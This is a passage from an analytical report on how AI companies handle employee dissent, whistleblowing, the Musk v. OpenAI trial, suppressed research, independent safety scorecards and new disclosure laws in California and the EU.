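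Before then, an outsider might have noticed how few former employees criticised OpenAI and concluded that most were satisfied. Milgrom's sceptical buyers can protect themselves because they know when a seller is withholding something, but almost nobody outside OpenAI knew about these agreements.

Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision that allowed it to. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signature proves only that he could have known. Less than a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

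Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had banned disparagement. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October, the company promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose terms that would discourage staff from raising such concerns in public.

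### What the law protects

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter in June 2024 calling for a "right to warn". Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be causing the problem. They asked companies to

- stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks;
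- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

They also pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

Under California's SB 53, an employee can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. The report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

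But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and they don't cover social media posts. An engineer who trains models and sees something alarming might not qualify. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026.

Anthropic's listing gave its staff another protection, because American law prohibits public companies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud. That could include a false statement about safety in a prospectus. Employees who object only that the company is moving too fast have much less protection, and this is the most common complaint among those who have resigned.

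### "Gambling with our lives"

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

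Coxon's resignation is better evidence of pressure inside Anthropic than of misconduct. He did not accuse the company of breaking a promise, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he never called the AI companies' safety work fake. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected a company under pressure to race to cut corners eventually. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

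He also addressed the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate danger to sell their products. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people "express fear privately". If he is right, companies express less fear in public than their leaders feel, the opposite of what critics of "doom marketing" allege. Anthropic's brief and impersonal treatment of extinction in its prospectus would be consistent with his claim. However, Anthropic recruits people who worry about extinction, so expressing fear there may also be a way to fit in.

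Several of Coxon's colleagues answered him publicly, and Newport found their replies more shocking than the resignation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) notes that many headlines left out his caveat that the risk from current models is low. Joe Benton, an Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

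Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that companies continue to develop AI despite the danger because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise develop the technology first. He wrote that many employees "desperately want to slow down". Economists and critics outside the companies had offered the same explanation, but Marks can observe how his colleagues justify their decisions.

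Coxon and his colleagues are more reliable about what people in the industry think than about what AI will do. Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of AI companies, makes this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He rejects the forecast of extinction but liked the posts for showing how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. Hubinger's 10 percent is also a personal judgement. It is good evidence that a senior employee is very worried, but much weaker evidence that the true probability is 10 percent.

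Coxon's first post drew well over 100 million views, while Leike's in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to growing public hostility to data centres and partly to people finding a claim more plausible the more often they hear it. According to Gizmodo, Coxon acknowledged that he wasn't revealing secrets.

### How Anthropic responded

Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report appears in ABC13 Houston's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That statement didn't address Coxon's argument that even the better safeguards were inadequate.

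Amodei conceded in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the dangers worse. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He also told an interviewer that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, a remark that CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) used as its headline.

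paddo objected that the two men agreed only about the danger. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wanted development to continue at a slower pace. The blogger concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". This was fair in September. In November Anthropic delayed a training run, which did cost something, though nobody has shown that the resignation influenced that decision.

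Some people suspected that Anthropic had staged the episode to attract attention before selling shares. The Wall Street Journal had an interview with Coxon ready 18 minutes before his first post, but people who resign to make a public statement often brief a journalist first. State of AI makes a better argument against the theory: no bank preparing a huge share sale would want the company's head of alignment science to announce that it had no plan for superintelligence.

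### How shares affect who speaks

Employees of AI companies often receive much of their pay in shares, which gives them a reason to protect the company's value, though for most individuals this reason is weaker than it sounds. If a researcher owns $2 million of shares and her public warning lowers the company's value by 0.1 percent, she loses $2,000. If the company cancels her shares because she spoke, she loses all $2 million. OpenAI's old exit agreements were so effective because they threatened employees with this larger loss.

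Unvested shares have a similar effect without any special agreement, because an employee who resigns or is dismissed usually loses them. Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His early departure is evidence of his sincerity, because he gave up equity he could have received by waiting until November to publish the same posts. He still owned OpenAI equity and might have gained by damaging one of its rivals, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

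Employees can criticize a company more easily once their wealth is secure. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, was 75 and at the end of a long career. The employees least likely to speak out are probably those with a large grant still to vest and perhaps a visa that depends on the job.

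Money can also influence what people believe. Someone who expects to become rich if the company succeeds has a reason to accept its argument that careful people should build AI first. Yet Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, large shareholdings do not prevent people from seeing the danger, though they may still be one reason people stay.

### Musk v. OpenAI

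Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, accused OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had donated to support. His lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. By then, lawyers had obtained private messages from years when the founders didn't expect outsiders to read them.

In a January 2016 email, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup". AI company founders have rarely left such direct evidence that they chose a public position partly to attract recruits. Sutskever also favored later secrecy for safety reasons, because he feared that someone unscrupulous could use published research to build unsafe AI.

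Brockman wrote in his 2017 diary that he didn't want to say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because if they created a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also asked himself in the diary what would take him to $1 billion. At the trial, he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion.

OpenAI said that Musk had taken the diary out of context. Musk had agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, and he had wanted to control it. The diary shows that Brockman was thinking about both money and the mission, and saw the risk of misleading people. It can't show which consideration decided the matter.

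Musk and OpenAI's other founders had largely agreed that the mission required investors. In December 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". This supports Hermle and Leicht's argument that a company can't stay at the frontier without large funders. It also undermines Musk's suggestion that only the others had compromised.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most relevant testimony about safety. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that the legal department did not think a new model needed to go before the board that reviewed safety before release. She said that what he told her was untrue. Sutskever testified that in 2023 he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

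Sutskever acknowledged that much of his material had come from Murati and that he had not checked it with others involved, so the two accounts are less independent than they appear. Both witnesses ran competing companies by the time they testified. Altman defended his honesty in court.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a court brief arguing that the nonprofit's control over the company had been important in recruiting staff. One of them, Todor Markov, who was working at Anthropic by then, declared under oath that he had come to see OpenAI's charter as a "smoke screen" that helped the company attract and keep idealistic people. OpenAI responded that the nonprofit would remain and that its mission would stay the same.

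*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post by a critic of Anthropic, similarly argues that the company is under strong pressure to appear to share its employees' values because it wants those employees to stay, and that its leaders have shifted towards OpenAI's positions. Some readers dispute the post. Leaders could also make such promises sincerely and later decide, perhaps wrongly, that the mission required something else.

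In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and the verdict neither confirms nor refutes the testimony about safety. Musk said he would appeal.

### Research that companies softened or held back

Employees have also accused companies of controlling what their researchers publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former staff said the company was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. One said the company had blocked a paper on a weakness in ChatGPT. Google DeepMind denied blocking papers about security flaws and said it publishes hundreds of papers a year.

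These restrictions affect safety in different ways. If a company keeps a new training method secret, it may slow its rivals, which Ding's model suggests can reduce danger. If it hides evidence that its AI model is less safe than another, customers and regulators will trust the model more than they should.

Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to jobs, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was struggling to do rigorous analysis while also acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but also build solutions, because it was itself putting AI into the world. OpenAI told Wired that it had expanded its economic research.

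Kwon's argument reasonably describes what a company should do, but it is a poor reason to delay a paper, because other people could also look for solutions if they knew about the problem.

Meta has faced better-documented accusations, although they concern virtual reality rather than AI models. In September 2025, two former researchers told a Senate committee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children who used its headsets. They and other staff had given Congress internal documents. Meta called the claims nonsense and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety. The number of approved studies doesn't disprove the accusation, which concerns studies that Meta stopped or altered.

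### The employees nobody hears from

People who resign and speak publicly are not a typical sample of staff. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously alarmed. If one in 20 of them resigns with a public warning, and one in 350 of the others leaves and publicly defends the company, there will be 15 warnings and two defences. Nearly 90 percent of the public statements will be warnings, although only 30 percent of the staff are alarmed.

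Silence among current employees biases the record in the other direction. They may share the concerns but fear losing their jobs, or think they can do more good by staying. Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether Coxon should have stayed for that reason. Marks has stayed because he hopes his safety research will make a catastrophe less likely, and was still able to speak.

Employees take less risk when they speak together. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). When the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting those limits. In their view, the government's approach "only works if none of us know where the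 others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

These letters show that concern extends well beyond the people who resign. They don't show what share of staff is concerned, because employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

A survey could answer that question if enough people replied. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17 percent, replied. Most didn't work at frontier companies, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

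Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees as part of its safety testing. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. Five initially said that it probably could or already did. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more doubtful on reflection, which brought the final count to zero. All five corrections may have been honest, but a company that rechecks only the answers that would bring stricter safety rules is more likely to get the result it wants.

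## How independent scorecards judge the companies' claims

Anthropic surveyed its staff about its model and chose which answers to recheck. Outside graders take away some of that discretion by deciding what to look for and how much it counts. But the graders still work mostly from documents that the companies wrote and chose to publish.

### From a document to a score

The White House commitments of 2023 are hard to grade because the companies promised things like "advancing privacy" without saying what would count as success. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), the first full study of whether they delivered, split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worth one point or nothing. It graded 16 companies, the last of which, Apple, signed in July 2024. It counted only what the companies had published about themselves by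 the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

One of the indicators comes from the seventh commitment, in which the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues gave a company this point if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. They collected policies, technical reports and blog posts by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Two researchers separately scored each company and recorded a source and a quotation for every score. The whole group discussed and settled any disagreements.

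One point under the seventh commitment went only to Google and Inflection, which had both described making safety assessments part of launch preparation and letting their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic did not get the point, which was worth a quarter of a company's score on that commitment and 3.3 percentage points overall.

These scores don't show that Inflection treated its safety staff better than Anthropic did. A zero meant only that the researchers hadn't found sufficient evidence. Microsoft had also hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, nine months before the cut-off date, so Inflection may have earned its point by describing staff, most of whom had left.

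OpenAI came first overall with 25 of 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. These six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. Apple came last with 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what the pledges required. If so, a high score is weak evidence that signing changed anything.

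### Do companies disclose what is cheap and welcome?

The scores varied much more between commitments than a general attitude to openness would explain.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with no points (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 0 |
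| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

There are two figures for model weights because Wang and colleagues score Palantir at 0 percent in their text and 100 percent in their tables. The overall average rounds to 53 percent with either score. The top figure is less impressive than it looks because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and mostly got those points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 percent.

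Disclosure theory predicts that companies publish information that some audience rewards and that costs little to reveal. The public reporting indicators fit this prediction well. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed unsuitable uses, but only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. A company can put all of this in one document, so publishing costs explain little of the gap, although carrying out safety evaluations costs more than writing a list of features.

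Companies may have scored low on model weights because they had legitimate reasons for secrecy. Precise details of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, and Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken security. But they point out that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company. OpenAI and Microsoft described a secure research environment with access controls, and Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats. General statements like these would not help a thief much, so secrecy is a good reason to withhold details but not to publish nothing at all. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they may have had little to protect.

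Rewards for finding flaws fit the theory less well. A company loses almost nothing by advertising such a reward, and a reward nobody knows about attracts no reports. Yet eight companies got no points. Their silence probably means they had no such scheme covering their AI, which is what Milgrom's sceptical buyers would have assumed.

No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, though such work should be cheap and good for a company's image. Anthropic got no credit for helping with society's greatest challenges, less than three months after Amodei had published a long essay on how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. The essay didn't count because the researchers wanted evidence of a programme.

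Stanford's transparency index gives a better test of whether customers matter. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four business-focused companies got about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models.

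The fourth of those companies was Amazon, which finished in a middle group that averaged only 36, so customers can't be the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. All five of the Frontier Model Forum members they scored were in the middle group. They guess that a large company wants to avoid an embarrassing score but gains little from an excellent one.

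### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade safety as a whole. It published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The index assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers.

Seven unpaid reviewers assigned the grades: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. Six are academics, and Revanur runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute gave them a file of evidence on each company. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

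It also sent the companies a 35-question survey about matters they rarely disclose, such as internal use of models and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and this was the first time since the index began that xAI had not replied.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
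|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
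| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy". Those three scored higher than the others mainly because they had published more relevant research and supported outside researchers.

The reviewers also found gaps in ordinary testing. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use, and it disclosed that outsiders finished their tests only after staff had been using the model widely. Disclosing this kind of detail exposes a company to criticism that its more secretive competitors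 avoid.

The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of these cases are clearer than others. Anthropic openly removed its promise, while the complaint about OpenAI concerns a clause on careless rivals that the company no longer has. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because companies now excuse each other from strict rules.

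On the Future of Life Institute's website, Russell went further and accused companies of planning to release new systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. The companies have since acted better than that. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and Anthropic has held back new models. But Anthropic no longer had a rule requiring it to wait, which was the panel's complaint.

### Grading only the text of the policy

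SaferAI takes a narrower approach, grading only safety frameworks and not research or test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each of 65 criteria from 0 to 100 percent, with equal weight for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. It gives fewer points for "we may consider" than for "we will", which makes sense because it assesses what companies have promised rather than what they do.

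Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best provision on every subject from its competitors would score 51 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. No company scored above 10 percent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and none reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it will accept. Unless a company defines that, outsiders cannot tell whether its safeguards meet its own standard.

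The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026. The 34 percent rating predates that update and applies to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

### Where the rankings agree

Five of the companies in the AI Safety Index also appear in at least two of the other three rankings.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (9 companies) | SaferAI, December 2025 (12) | Stanford transparency index, December 2025 (13) | White House study, evidence to end of 2024 (16) |
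|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 2nd | 7th | 1st |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 3rd | 5th | 5th | 3rd |
| Meta | 4th | 4th | 9th | 5th equal |
| xAI | 7th | 8th equal | 12th equal | Not scored |

Anthropic does well in all four rankings, and xAI does badly in the three that include it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the rankings were independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, though its own reviewers did the scoring. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Stanford index. All the graders also had access to many of the same public documents.

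The scorecards' rankings differ mostly because they measure different things. OpenAI ranked first in the White House study, which covered red-teaming and sharing information with government. It ranked seventh in the Stanford index, which covered training data and computing power, and got no points there for basic information about its model. A company can be very open about how it builds a model without showing that the model is safe. IBM received the highest transparency score Stanford has ever given, but a year earlier Wang and colleagues had found no evidence of red-teaming by IBM.

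Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind because Meta described more explicitly how its models might cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's panel, which also considered conduct and research, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scored companies on what they disclose about their models after release, ranked OpenAI first and Meta last of nine companies.

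### Objections to the grades

The most common objection is that graders reward what companies publish rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues accept that a careful company with brief documents could score below a careless one with detailed documents. They answer that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, so a missing detail is a fault. This is a good reason to grade the framework, but not to treat the result as a grade for the company.

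The Future of Life Institute's panel does consider some of the companies' conduct. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They had more trouble judging DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

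Graders can test the models themselves, so that a company can't raise its score by rewriting a policy. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones in *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026). The index includes attempts to get around the refusals. These tests cover only a small part of safety, and they don't show whether a company would stop training a dangerous model.

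Auditors with access to internal records could check much more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Companies can also write their policies to suit the graders. SaferAI helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, and then ranked it third of twelve, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclosed SaferAI's involvement. The ranking may simply show that risk management experts write better policies, but it also shows how much a company can gain by knowing the criteria. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those that didn't.

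Wording commitments to please graders can do some good. If a company replaces "may" with "will" to gain a few points, employees, journalists and courts can later quote the stronger word against it. The danger is that the company gets the points and never keeps the promise.

Another problem is that the scores depend so much on judgement. The two scorers in the White House study initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. They would have agreed about half the time if they had awarded points at random, about as often as the final scores did. Their agreement was therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect, mainly because the commitments were so vague. Only one point separated OpenAI from Anthropic, so their order means very little.

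Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28 and the boundary is 2.3. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the panel broadly agreed or a few severe reviewers pulled a score down.

Finally, the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subjects it grades. It lists the index on its home page beside campaigns such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and writes in its two-page summary of the index that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the institute organised. A company could sensibly oppose that statement and still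 take safety seriously.

These two indicators probably had little effect on the ranking. If reviewers gave the ten indicators for information sharing equal weight, endorsing the statement was worth at most 0.07 points overall. That could have raised OpenAI's grade back to a C+ but could not have changed the order of the top four.

The existential safety domain matters more, because many people in the industry would dispute how much a company should plan for AI that doesn't exist yet. Without that domain, Anthropic would have received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, in the same order. The institute's priorities therefore lead it to grade the leading companies lower than some other graders would, but they don't explain why Anthropic comes first.

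The indicator for military use also depends on a choice of values. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" even though it had refused the Pentagon's terms. A defence ministry might have graded the same conduct the opposite way.

### Does a high grade predict a kept promise?

A proper test of whether grades predict which companies keep their promises would need grades from before each promise fell due. The first AI Safety Index, from late 2024, allows a very small test, because it graded three companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and had not yet done so. Zhipu had a D, xAI a D- and Meta an F. Meta then published a framework and xAI published a draft. Zhipu, which had the best grade of the three, published nothing and still hasn't under its new name, Z.ai. Three companies are too few to prove anything, but in this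 case the grades did not help predict which companies would publish.

Later low grades seem to fit conduct better. xAI had a D in July 2025, the month it released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's abilities and risks. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a failure to follow through on xAI's commitment to share its test results. They also note that xAI removed specific danger thresholds in its draft framework from the final version that August, after Grok 4 had exceeded the ones for hacking. Mistral's F also matches its failure to publish a framework, but reviewers already knew about that failure when they graded the company, so the grade didn't predict it.

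High grades are a mixed guide to whether companies keep their safety commitments. OpenAI had a C, with the second-highest score in the AI Safety Index, when its framework required it to pause, and it did. Yet in the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research, using evidence from a period in which the company had disbanded its Superalignment team, reportedly without delivering the computing power it had promised. OpenAI had still published a good deal of research, so the point was fair under the study's rules, which didn't cover the promise that mattered most to the team.

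Anthropic's case is the most awkward for anyone relying on the grades. The AI Safety Index panel gave the company the top grade in December 2025, and less than three months later Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The panel then raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from a C+ to a B-, having raised it from a C the time before. Reviewers liked the new policy's detailed definitions and outside reviews of risk reports, which evidently outweighed the lost promise. That may be reasonable, since outside reviews could do more good than a promise to pause that is never carried out. But someone who looked only at the grade would have concluded that Anthropic's commitments were getting stronger.

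### Have the grades changed what companies do?

The Stanford index once had a clear effect on disclosure. For the 2024 edition, its researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of this information was substantial, such as how much computing power a company had used to train its model. The average score rose from 37 to 58 in about seven months.

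Most of that gain disappeared in 2025, when the average fell to 41. The researchers had made several indicators harder, so the scores aren't fully comparable, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs disclosed its training energy and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30 percent of the companies Stanford approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent a year earlier. Anthropic was among those that didn't submit one, so the researchers collected the information themselves.

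Scores in the AI Safety Index have changed less among the leaders than among the other companies.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

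DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half, although the company never published a safety framework. Changes in the evidence, indicators or reviewers probably explain some of this, so small changes in other companies' scores deserve little attention.

Meta improved in both later editions, partly because of its more detailed framework. But the Future of Life Institute observes that Meta and several others updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so Meta may have been responding to legal requirements rather than to reviewers. In the December edition, the Institute credited Z.ai with indicating that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but seven months later the panel gave Z.ai another F in that domain.

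## What changes when the law requires publication

Outside graders can mark a company down for staying silent, but only a government can order it to publish. California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to publish, and New York will from January 2027. Comparing the documents companies wrote before and after these laws applied gives some idea of how legal duties change their promises.

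### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The heaviest apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must, in the wording METR quotes, "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they set danger thresholds, protect their model weights and use outside assessors. But they choose their own thresholds, and the law doesn't require a rule for halting development.

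A company can still withdraw a promise, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report covers the results of the company's risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played. The system cards that companies already publish with their models can count as this report. About every three months, the company must send a state agency its assessment of the risks from using its models internally, but the public doesn't see these assessments.

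Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, but they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why. In disclosure theory, readers can be sceptical about an omission only if they know about it, so this rule could matter as much as the duty to publish.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about their frameworks. DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added that exception late and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, and only the state attorney general can seek penalties.

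### The European and New York laws

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

A company can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), they also promise to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its risks are acceptable. Signatories give their full frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, but have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the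 risks.
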